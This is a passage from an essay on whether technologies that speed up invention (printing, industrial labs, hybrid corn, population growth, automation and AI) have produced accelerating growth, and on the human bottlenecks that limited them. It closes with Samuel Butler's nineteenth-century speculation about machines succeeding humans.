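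Most of the advantage went to ports. In other cities, early printing had only a small effect, which could have been due to chance. Dittmar argues that printed textbooks taught merchants to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit, and later to keep double-entry accounts. These skills were worth most where long-distance trade was cheap. Dittmar thinks print did less to spread industrial techniques, which still travelled mainly with skilled workers. The study is therefore good evidence that printing helped commerce, but it provides little evidence about whether printing sped up invention.

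### Whether print made knowledge reliable

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that printing changed intellectual life, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that print gave texts a stable form, so scholars in different countries could consult the same page, notice the same error and build on one another's corrections. Her examples include Tycho's tables and Ortelius's atlas.

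Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were not especially stable or trustworthy. Printers pirated one another's work, changed texts without permission and introduced errors, and readers often could not tell a good edition from a bad one. In his account, people made print reliable through institutions. The Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who had the right to print each book. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, recorded who had made a discovery and when.

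Both arguments can explain why the benefits took so long to appear. A press could print a thousand matching copies of a table in 1500, but readers also needed a reason to believe the table. If Johns is right, a faster press would not have helped much with building trust, because that took other people and other kinds of work.

### Science and knowing why a technique works

In Mokyr's account, science added knowledge of why techniques work, which he calls their epistemic base. People had already made steel without metallurgy, brewed beer without knowing about yeast, and inoculated against smallpox without immunology. A technique with a narrow epistemic base can still improve through trial and error, but its users have little idea what to try next.

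Mokyr compares this to trying every bottle on a shelf, and says that a better epistemic base can at least reduce the number of shelves. Suppose ten shelves hold 100 bottles each, and only one bottle works. Someone who tries them in random order needs about 500 attempts on average. If theory rules out nine shelves, the average falls to about 50. People who know the theory are also less likely to spend their lives on perpetual motion or turning lead into gold.

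Bleaching is one of Mokyr's examples. The growing textile industry of the late eighteenth century could not bleach cloth fast enough. The chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had discovered chlorine, and Claude Berthollet found that it bleaches. Mokyr finds it hard to see how the industry would have solved the problem without their discoveries, since nothing in a bleacher's experience pointed to an unknown gas.

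New technology also helped science. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 gave chemists a steady electric current, which they used to isolate elements. Humphry Davy, one of the first to do so, called the battery an "alarm bell to experimenters in every part of Europe".

Mokyr also points out how little science achieved at first. In the early seventeenth century, the philosopher Francis Bacon had called for useful knowledge that would improve people's lives, but the results were meagre for most of the eighteenth century. The main inventions in textiles owed little to science. Davy wrote the standard text on agricultural chemistry in 1813 but admitted that the field was in its infancy. Doctors could do little about infectious diseases they did not understand. The same methods worked much faster on some problems than on others because some were inherently harder.

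Mokyr says that, as far as anyone knows, useful knowledge has not run into decreasing returns, while Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity has been falling almost everywhere. These claims seem to conflict but are partly compatible. Mokyr argues that total knowledge can keep growing because each specialist masters a smaller share of it. Further progress could still require ever more specialists.

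### The collective brain

Specialists can use one another's knowledge only if they are in contact. Some anthropologists think this was true long before science existed. In their view, known as the collective-brain hypothesis, a society's technology depends less on how clever its members are than on how many of them share what they know.

Joseph Henrich put the idea into a model in 2004. Each generation of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a lucky or gifted learner sometimes does better, and this is more likely in a large group. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

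−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary. Skill holds steady when the population, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577). Keeping the skill takes about 83 people if α is five times β, and about 620 if it is seven times β. Harder skills therefore need larger populations, and a group that shrinks or becomes isolated may lose them. Above that size, each doubling of the population adds 0.69β to the gain in skill per generation, so a million extra people make little difference to a population that already has many millions.

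Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where people stopped making some tools after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reply that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points were easy to make, and the Tasmanians went on to make woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder. They also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the most skilled person available. When everyone learns only from a parent, the model no longer links population to skill.

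Field studies have found mixed evidence that larger populations have more complex tools. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Islands with fewer people had simpler tools. The sample was small, but Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding societies around the world. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. An earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups found no such link, and the risk of food shortage predicted their tools better.

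Vaesen and colleagues, who include the lead researcher of that study of farmers, counted eight tests that also controlled for other influences, of which two supported the hypothesis. They add that larger societies have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who get more practice. This could also explain the correlation, and neither favourable study controlled for it. Derex and Mesoudi defend the hypothesis in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*. They note that some of the unfavourable studies reused the same data. They also argue that the hypothesis concerns how many people exchange information, and that a count of one group leaves out its neighbours. This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because past contact between groups is hard to measure.

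### Experiments on groups and copying

Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex's team had 366 male students learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups were less likely to let a tool get worse, more likely to improve it, and more likely to keep making both kinds of tool. However, Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

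Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that support an effect of group size. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports a large experiment that does not, in which 543 students made paper planes. Each student in a chain of eight generations first studied planes from the previous generation. When students saw one plane, the planes flew 1.2 metres farther by the end of the chain. When they saw two or four, there was no reliable improvement, although the best of those planes were better. Students copied less accurately when they saw more planes, perhaps because there was too much to remember. They had to look at every plane, whereas participants in some of the supporting experiments could go straight to the best. Access to more ideas may therefore help only people who have a way to choose between them.

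Too much contact may also reduce the variety of ideas. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that groups could make more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time, and that large, partly connected groups did best. Derex and Mesoudi explain that people who can all see one another's work tend to settle on the same solution, which leaves them fewer different ideas to combine.

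*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that bears most directly on written records. In it, 570 people tried to discover virtual tools by combining simpler ones. In some conditions, four people worked in turn for 25 minutes each, and each inherited the previous person's list of recipes but still had to remake the tools on it. The second person spent 20% of the session rebuilding inherited tools, and the fourth spent 35%. A single person who worked for four sessions on separate days scored far higher than a chain of four, and spent only about 3 minutes of the last session rebuilding, compared with almost 9 for the fourth person in a chain.

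In the chains, rebuilding took about 1.6 minutes longer with each new person. If that continued, repeating earlier work would take up the whole session after roughly ten more people. Derex and colleagues point to theoretical models in which progress stalls for this reason. Even if a record preserves a recipe perfectly, each new person still needs time to learn to use it.

### Whether these technologies improved themselves

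For a long time, printers mostly did not use books to spread better ways of printing. The earliest known published instructions for casting type appeared in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia* in 1540, about 90 years after Gutenberg's first press. By then, printing had spread to most of Europe through apprentices. The next major improvements came after 1800, when printers adopted iron presses and then steam-driven ones. Books may have helped engineers develop ironworking and steam power, but if so, printers waited more than three centuries to benefit.

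In Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, if printing doubled researchers' productivity (ν) once, the growth rate of ideas would at first double too. With a loop strength φ of 0.5, growth would then slow to its earlier rate, leaving four times as many ideas as there would otherwise have been. Faster growth would last only if the meta-technology kept improving or raised φ itself, by making old ideas easier to build on. Better libraries and indexes could plausibly have raised φ. With 1% more researchers each year, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift long-run growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. The fall in book prices, which was quick for fifty years and then slow for three hundred, looks more like a single gain.

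Scientists kept improving their own methods, though slowly. Mokyr credits John Smeaton, who improved Newcomen's engine, as one of the first engineers to test a machine by changing one part at a time and keeping the rest the same. About 170 years after Smeaton's experiments, in the 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that researchers on an English experimental farm could learn more from the same number of plots by varying several things at once.

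## The industrial research laboratory as a method of invention

While Smeaton and Fisher showed researchers how to learn more from each experiment, companies found a way to run far more experiments by paying people to do research full time. In "The Nineteenth Century," a chapter of *Science and the Modern World*, Whitehead (1925) called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of that century. He estimated that writing took about a thousand years to develop and the steam engine about a hundred, and observed that nineteenth-century engineers, unlike anyone in the age of writing, expected further advances and worked towards them deliberately. Turning a scientific idea into a usable product still took a lot of design work, and the new method was to have trained professionals attack the difficulties in that work one after another.

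MIT Technology Review's *Reinventing Invention* (2004) takes Whitehead's remark about the invention of "the method of invention" to include company laboratories, although Whitehead mainly credits German technical schools and universities. Companies hired the graduates into salaried teams, divided each problem among specialists, and tested on a large scale. They paid for new research with the profits from earlier inventions, which made the laboratory part of a feedback loop.

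### Chemists in the dye works

The English chemist William Perkin discovered the first successful synthetic dye in 1856, and British and French firms led the new industry at first. Several of the larger German firms set up research organizations between 1877 and 1883, according to *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900* (Homburg, 1992). These firms already employed university chemists, but mostly to manage production and analyse materials. Homburg thinks the crucial step was creating a hierarchy in which senior chemists directed assistants' research.

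August Bernthsen of BASF recalled that the firm told him to look for ideas in competitors' patent applications. A visitor to Bayer's works at Leverkusen, whose account Fordham University reproduces, saw benches supplied with electricity, steam and compressed air, and reported that a research chemist earned about £100 in the first year.

ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008) puts the German share of the world dye industry at about 50% by 1870 and 85% in 1900. Germany therefore had about half the market before its firms had research laboratories, so the laboratories did not create its lead, though they may have helped to extend it.

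### Edison's invention factory

In 1876 Thomas Edison used the profits from telegraph inventions to build a laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* reports that he promised a minor invention every ten days and a big one about every six months. Rutgers University, which publishes Edison's papers, gives six weeks for the minor ones. At the ten-day rate, five years would produce about 180 minor inventions and ten big ones. Rutgers lists a telephone transmitter, the phonograph and the first complete system of electric lighting as the main products of those years.

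The lighting system shows how the team worked. In the autumn of 1878 Edison expected to have a practical lamp within weeks, but the platinum wires in the first designs melted or broke. The staff studied old patents and rival systems, and noticed that other lamps drew large currents, which needed thick and expensive copper cables. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power. The heat lost in a cable is proportional to the square of the current, so at half the current a cable with a quarter of the copper loses the same amount of heat. To run at a high voltage and a low current, Edison's lamp needed a high resistance.

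Platinum filaments proved unreliable. In October 1879 Edison's team tried carbonized cotton thread, which worked because they had spent months improving vacuum pumps for the platinum lamps. Others in the laboratory had meanwhile built a better generator, meters, switches and fuses. The lamp had taken a year instead of the expected few weeks, but much of the system around it was ready.

Edison opened a larger laboratory at West Orange in 1887. Millard and Carlson (1987), in *A History of Edison's West Orange Laboratory 1887-1931*, say it was built for more than 100 staff, when the Bell telephone company's laboratory had 29. Experimenters worked beside a machine shop, so mechanics could alter a model as they built it. One room imitated a power station, and the laboratory tested cables and meters by supplying electricity to nearby houses. Millard and Carlson quote a boast that inventions that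 once took months now took two or three days.

Edison's output did not speed up after the move. For the next 35 years, Rutgers lists a motion picture camera, better phonographs, an ore-refining system, a storage battery and improvements in making cement. That is about one main product every seven years, compared with one every 20 months at Menlo Park. The count is crude, since it leaves out smaller inventions and Edison had businesses to run, but it gives no sign that a bigger laboratory and more experience sped up invention.

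### General Electric and Bell Labs

General Electric (GE), which had absorbed Edison's lighting business, opened a laboratory in 1900 and told its stockholders that the laboratory would do only "original research". Historians often treat the laboratories of GE and AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, as the first true industrial research laboratories because their staff had more scientific training than Edison's. Millard and Carlson object that Edison's staff also did basic research when there was no science to borrow, and that every company laboratory worked for profit in the end.

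AT&T set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925. Vacuum tubes burned out, so telephone networks needed longer-lasting amplifiers and switches. In 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, of William Shockley's group, built the first transistor. The next year their colleague Claude Shannon published a theory of information, which measures messages in bits and gives the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry them reliably.

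The transistor and Shannon's information theory both later became useful for research. Transistors made computers small, cheap and reliable enough for most laboratories to own one. Shannon's theory guided the design of error-correcting codes, which let computers and instruments store and send data accurately. Richard Hamming, another Bell Labs mathematician, devised an early code because the laboratory's computer kept abandoning weekend jobs when it detected an error. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie later wrote the Unix operating system at Bell Labs, and researchers around the world adopted it.

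### How much the firm kept

Most of this loop ran outside Bell Labs. AT&T began licensing the transistor to other manufacturers in 1952. Shockley left to start a company in California, and a group of its employees, including Gordon Moore, later left to found Fairchild. Firms like these developed the chips for later computers, and Bell's scientists benefited as customers, much as scientists elsewhere did.

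An antitrust settlement of 1956 went further and made Bell license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that this increased later inventions building on those patents by 17%, mainly at young and small companies. The published version (2020) found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that Bell kept its telephone monopoly, which left newcomers little room in that market.

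The 17% measures the effect of free licences, not the share of the benefits that Bell had kept until then. It does suggest that Bell's patents had been holding others back, and that outsiders could use its discoveries in ways Bell had not. Hanson's imaginary UberTool would have had to keep outsiders from using its discoveries like this and make all the follow-on inventions itself.

### Hybrid corn

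Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, applied the phrase "method of inventing" to a way of breeding maize rather than to a laboratory. Breeders self-pollinate plants for at least four years and keep the best lines. These inbred plants are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores vigour in the offspring, some of which yield more than ordinary maize. The first hybrid seed was expensive because it had to grow on a weak inbred parent. In 1918 Donald Jones, at a Connecticut research station, proposed crossing two hybrids so that the seed would grow on a vigorous plant.

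Breeders using Jones's double cross had to develop separate varieties for each region's climate, which is why Griliches called the double cross "an invention of a method of inventing". Iowa's farmers planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrids in 1935 and 90% in 1940. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, and that good ones reached the American South about a decade after the Corn Belt.

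Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, explain why such a method runs into diminishing returns. They treat breeding as a search through many possible varieties. If the values of the varieties follow an exponential distribution, the best of n varieties has an expected value of about:

θ + s × (0.577 + ln n)

Here θ is the lowest value and s measures how widely the values vary. Henrich's model of the most skilled person in a group contains the same expression. A station that tests 100 varieties a year will have tested 1,000 after ten years. To make the same gain again, it must have tested 10,000 in total, which takes another 90 years.

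Breeders can escape this by collecting wild plants or developing new parent lines, which improves the whole range of varieties they search. Evenson and Kislev call this recharge. International crop centres, which did much of this work for developing countries, employed under 5% of the agricultural scientists in national and international programmes combined. Yet 36% of the new varieties came directly from the centres' crosses, and another 20% had a parent from the centres.

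Even with recharge, corn breeding did not accelerate. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an evidence review in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, reports that research on corn yields rose 6-fold on a broad measure and more than 20-fold on a narrow one, while yield growth did not increase. Some of that research had other aims, such as pest resistance, but a shift toward those aims could explain the whole gap only if the share devoted to yields had fallen by 83 to 95%. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* argues that hybrids drew money away from every other kind of breeding, so nobody knows how well the alternatives would have done.

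### AI as a method of inventing

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, extend Griliches's idea to AI. They distinguish a method of inventing from a general-purpose technology, which many industries use, which leads to further inventions in them, and which itself keeps improving. The genetically engineered laboratory mouse, for example, is only a method of inventing, since it changed medical research but is useless for designing aircraft. Deep learning, in which a program learns from data through many layers of simple calculations, could be both, because scientists in almost every field have to classify things and make predictions. Among papers published from 1990 to 2015, those on learning systems shifted markedly towards applications after 2009.

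Recent evidence from companies is favourable but modest. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, studied 2,600 listed American firms and about 791,000 patents filed between 2011 and 2021. After adopting AI, firms produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Their productivity rose about 8.9% relative to non-adopters. The economists estimate that this added about 0.6% to economy-wide productivity in a typical year after adoption. However, the patents predate today's AI models, and a growing share of them built on the firms' existing work.

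Acharya and colleagues also describe Microsoft's search for a battery electrolyte. AI models cut 32.6 million candidate materials to about 500,000, and further models and physical simulations cut these to about 150. AI filters and experts then chose 18 for the laboratory. The project took less than nine months instead of years. The screening narrowed the search, as Mokyr says theory does, but chemists still had to make and test the material.

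Morse and Nain (2026), in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, use citations to identify patents outside information technology that draw on AI, and find that the United States has a dominant and growing share of them. Citations are evidence that inventors use AI, but they do not measure how much faster those inventors work as a result.

### More researchers, but no faster growth

American productivity growth did not rise between 1950 and 1987, even though the number of scientists and engineers in research grew from about 200,000 to nearly a million, by Jones's count. If better tools and organization had made research accelerate, productivity should have grown faster and faster over the twentieth century. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while progress per unit of effort fell by a factor of 41, which implies that productivity growth fell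 by more than two fifths.

Better research tools should have helped, but something else outweighed their effect, as in the chip industry. What's New Under the Sun explains that, in some growth models, a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth because their equipment keeps improving.

One explanation is that the laboratory raised the level of invention once, as printing may have done. Another is that ideas became harder to find and companies made up for it by hiring more people. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return to research of about 0.3 for the whole economy. If λ is 1, that return means a loop strength of about −2.3, so each advance makes the next one considerably harder. Even if laboratories had permanently doubled what each researcher achieved, productivity would have ended up only roughly 23% higher (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

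Growth in the number of researchers matters much more in this calculation. If productivity had been growing by 2% a year in the 1930s and research effort had then stayed constant, productivity would have risen by about 70% over the next 70 years, and its growth rate would have fallen below 0.4% a year. If effort instead grew by 4.3% a year, with the same return, productivity would grow by 1.3% a year in the long run.

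The second explanation therefore fits better, although national productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research. The two explanations are compatible, since employing a million researchers would have been hard without laboratories to organize them. Cotton and wheat are exceptions, because their yields kept growing steadily through long periods when research on them hardly grew.

### The retreat from basic research

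Large companies later withdrew from much of their basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in view. The American government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, and AT&T passed most of Bell Labs to a new company, Lucent, in 1996. Its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, gave up basic physics research in 2008. A monopoly could afford discoveries that mostly helped others, but a firm facing competitors had more reason to pay only for work it could use itself. (AI companies have a stronger incentive, since their own researchers use the models they develop.)

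Universities and governments continued to fund basic research, so companies could still use new discoveries they hadn't made themselves. Fewer discoveries may have come from people who also knew a company's practical problems, as Bardeen and Shannon did. But companies' retreat from basic research cannot have started the slowdown in American productivity growth, which began in the early 1970s, when Bell Labs was still part of the telephone monopoly.

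## Why human researchers stayed the bottleneck

Companies could equip their laboratories better every year, but they still had to recruit people to do the research. The same was true for the makers of lathes, compilers and particle accelerators. Each technology let researchers do more, but none of them produced researchers. In the Jones equation, these technologies added to A, the stock of ideas, while L, the number of researchers, grew mostly for other reasons.

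Revenue from a successful technology could pay for more researchers, as it did with computer chips. But the money mostly drew educated people away from other work. Raising and training a new researcher still took more than twenty years, and chipmakers could not shorten that.

### When technology did produce people

Human population is the hardest case for this explanation, because better farming fed more people, and some of them thought of better ways to farm. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled this feedback loop with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so better technology leads to a larger population instead of higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found that this describes the world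 before industry fairly well. The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, which everyone can then use.

Suppose output is A × N^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and N is the number of people. The exponent is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then A / N^(1/3), which stays constant only if N grows as the cube of A. A 1% better technology therefore supports about 3% more people, who have 3% more ideas. Existing ideas also affect research directly, with a strength of φ, so the total strength of the loop is 3 + φ. The loop accelerates if this total exceeds 1, which means φ must be above −2. That is far easier to meet than the usual condition, which requires φ itself to exceed 1.

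In Kremer's simplest version φ is 1, and the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. The historical estimates roughly follow this pattern:

| Year | World population | Growth a year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
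| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Across the whole series, each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point more growth a year.

Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with one another around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the sea over the land between them. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia about 0.03. Tasmania had about the same density as Australia but simpler technology, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in order of size by luck. But the regions also differed in climate and land quality, and Vaesen and colleagues have since disputed how much technology the Tasmanians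 lost.

### Doubts about the ancient figures

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It argues that growth may have accelerated only once, around the Industrial Revolution, rather than throughout history.

A fairly small error in a population estimate could create a false acceleration. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, these rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, which are almost the same.

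According to a long reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the ancient data are indeed poor, but the better data since 1500 clearly show acceleration. According to another comment on the essay, growth need not rise in strict proportion to size, and since 10,000 BC the growth rate of world output has risen with output to the power of an estimated 0.55. That corresponds to a loop strength of 1.55, still above the threshold, though this estimate also uses ancient figures.

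The model's result also depends on φ. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the modern American economy imply a φ of about −2.1, which would lower the strength of the population loop to 0.9, just below the threshold. Modern American research may be a poor guide to invention among ancient farmers, but the calculation shows that even a loop that produces people can fall below the threshold if ideas become hard enough to find.

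### How the population loop ended

Population can grow only so fast, however quickly technology improves. In Kremer's full model, technology eventually grew faster than population, so incomes rose. Richer families then had fewer children, perhaps because parents' time had become more valuable and education mattered more. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then began to fall, although technology kept improving.

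The link from better technology to more people had weakened and then reversed. The loop no longer produced enough new researchers to keep accelerating, even though people had not run out of ideas. Growth probably accelerated while better technology led to more people, and that acceleration ended when technology no longer had this effect. The case therefore supports this explanation, although it seemed to contradict it.

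### When a tenth of the work stays human

Instruments and computers took a different route, by doing part of a researcher's work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If m is the share of the original time that a machine speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole job speeds up by:

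1 / ((1 − m) + m / s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines can do 90 days' worth of the work. If they do it ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If they do it instantly, the project still takes the ten days of human work, so it can be at most ten times faster. Automating 99% of the work would raise that limit to 100 times.

Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

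In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the economist Benjamin Jones derives a rule for research that needs both people and machines. Making the machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by their share of spending. If a laboratory spends 40% of its budget on machines, research speeds up by 0.4%. The speedup stays below 1% while people do any of the work, and it shrinks as the machines improve, because the tasks they do become cheap and take up less of the budget.

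### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs fixed proportions of each kind of work. In practice, a chemist with free computer simulations might run thousands more of them and do fewer laboratory tests. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. When σ is 0, the proportions are fixed. When σ is between 0 and 1, every kind of task is still essential, and the scarcest ones, which economists call weak links, hold back the rest.

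Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use this approach to model an economy that gradually automates its tasks. Their equations imply that if a share m of the tasks becomes free and everyone moves to the remaining ones, output can rise by a factor of at most (1 / (1 − m))^(1 / (1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make a similar calculation in which people stay where they are, so the remaining tasks get no extra workers. With 90% of the work free, the limits are:

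| Elasticity σ | If people move to the remaining tasks | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | no gain |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The tenfold limit can therefore be too low if free work can partly replace human work, or too high if, for example, the laboratory technicians whose work disappears cannot do the theorists' work. The right value of σ for research is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy, and Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour and computation replace each other in AI research.

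Weak links can also explain why two centuries of automation did not make growth accelerate indefinitely. In Aghion and colleagues' model, automating a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year produces steady growth. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, automating 1% of them a year gives annual growth of about 2%. The automated goods become cheap and take up less of people's spending, as food has done, so growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

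Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had still improved as they did, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is rough because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, and because it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

### The burden of knowledge

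The work left to people also took longer to learn. Every discovery adds to what newcomers may have to know, but each generation is born knowing no more than the last. Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying longer, or by specializing more narrowly and working with people who know other fields.

Jones looked for signs of this among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors in *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005). The average age at which they made their great achievements rose by about six years over the twentieth century, and the age at which they began producing major ideas rose by about eight. In the published version (Jones, 2010), he found that they did not make up for the later start by being more productive after early middle age. If researchers are productive until 60, those who start at 31 instead of 23 lose 22% of their productive years.

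In a companion study of American patents, he found that inventors' age at their first patent was also rising, by more than half a year per decade, and that the average number of inventors per patent was growing by about 17% per decade. These trends suggest that research productivity fell partly because people needed more time to learn, even if the discoveries themselves were no harder. In Derex and colleagues' experiment, each new person similarly spent more of the session rebuilding inherited tools.

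Commenters on *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the blog LessWrong, ask whether ageing populations could explain the trend. Jones tested this and found that an older workforce was not enough to explain it, because innovators also became less productive at young ages. The commenters' stronger objection is that new knowledge can replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Chemists do not need to learn alchemy, algebra spares students much of Greek geometry, and FORTRAN spared programmers from learning each machine's instructions. But the rising ages suggest that such simplifications have not kept up with the growth of knowledge. Team size is weaker evidence, since teams may also grow because equipment becomes larger and more expensive.

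### The end of human computers

Machines have sometimes removed a human bottleneck completely. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living, and much of astronomy and engineering depended on such people. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of one artillery shell. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army funded during the Second World War, took about 30 seconds, and the occupation soon disappeared.

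People have also removed bottlenecks by redesigning the work. Once passengers could choose a floor by pressing a button, lifts no longer needed operators. When Intel doubted that it could find enough engineers for the 486, it had programs generate much of the control circuitry. Neither change required a machine that could do everything the operator or engineer had done. Judging by the tasks that machines cannot yet do may therefore lead us to overestimate how long people will remain necessary.

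But the bottleneck often moved to other people. ENIAC's first programmers had been human computers, and programming soon became a major cost of running a computer. Likewise, chip research needed 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, even as software took over much of the design.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI's effect on growth to weak links, the tasks that limit output even when others are automated. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. If they can never do the last few per cent, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Timing also matters. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest of Jones's scenarios reaches 13%, mainly because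 Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. Past automation is good evidence that removing one human task tends to expose another, but it doesn't show whether this will continue indefinitely.

### Limits other than labour

Progress also depended on customers and funding, which extra researchers would not have supplied. Toolmakers needed customers such as bicycle makers to bring them new problems and pay for the solutions, and Cornwall's engineers had less to do when its mines declined. Physicists who want a successor to the Large Hadron Collider need governments to pay for it.

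The figures for research effort do not separate these limits. The increase for chips includes equipment as well as staff, so it shows that progress required more resources, but not that people were the scarcest. More direct evidence about people comes from Intel, which feared it could not find enough engineers, and from Ramsden's dividing engine, which few craftsmen could reproduce.

Money can relieve some shortages. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI, for example, more capable systems earn revenue that pays for more chips and data. Money helps less when experiments take a fixed time. With more staff and land, corn breeders could have developed more inbred lines at once, but each line would still have taken at least four years.

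## Past predictions of runaway technology and how they fared

Since the nineteenth century, several writers have predicted that technology would accelerate beyond human control or towards some final limit. Some gave dates, but few considered what the process might run short of.

### Butler and the breeding of machines

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, explain that Butler saw machines developing far faster than animals or plants and concluded that people were "creating our own successors". He thought machines would treat people kindly as long as they needed someone to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring.

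Butler described a fuller mechanism in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). No machine has to copy itself, because a society of machines can reproduce together, relying on people much as plants rely on bees. People keep breeding better machines because they profit from them, and the improvements accumulate over generations.

Butler set no date for his prediction, so the passage of time cannot prove it wrong. The mechanism he described fits the machine-tool industry fairly well, since machines made other machines and paying customers drove the improvements. But people still chose each improvement, whereas in later stories by S. Fowler Wright (1929) and John W. Campbell (1932), the machines design their own successors.

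### Adams and the square root of history

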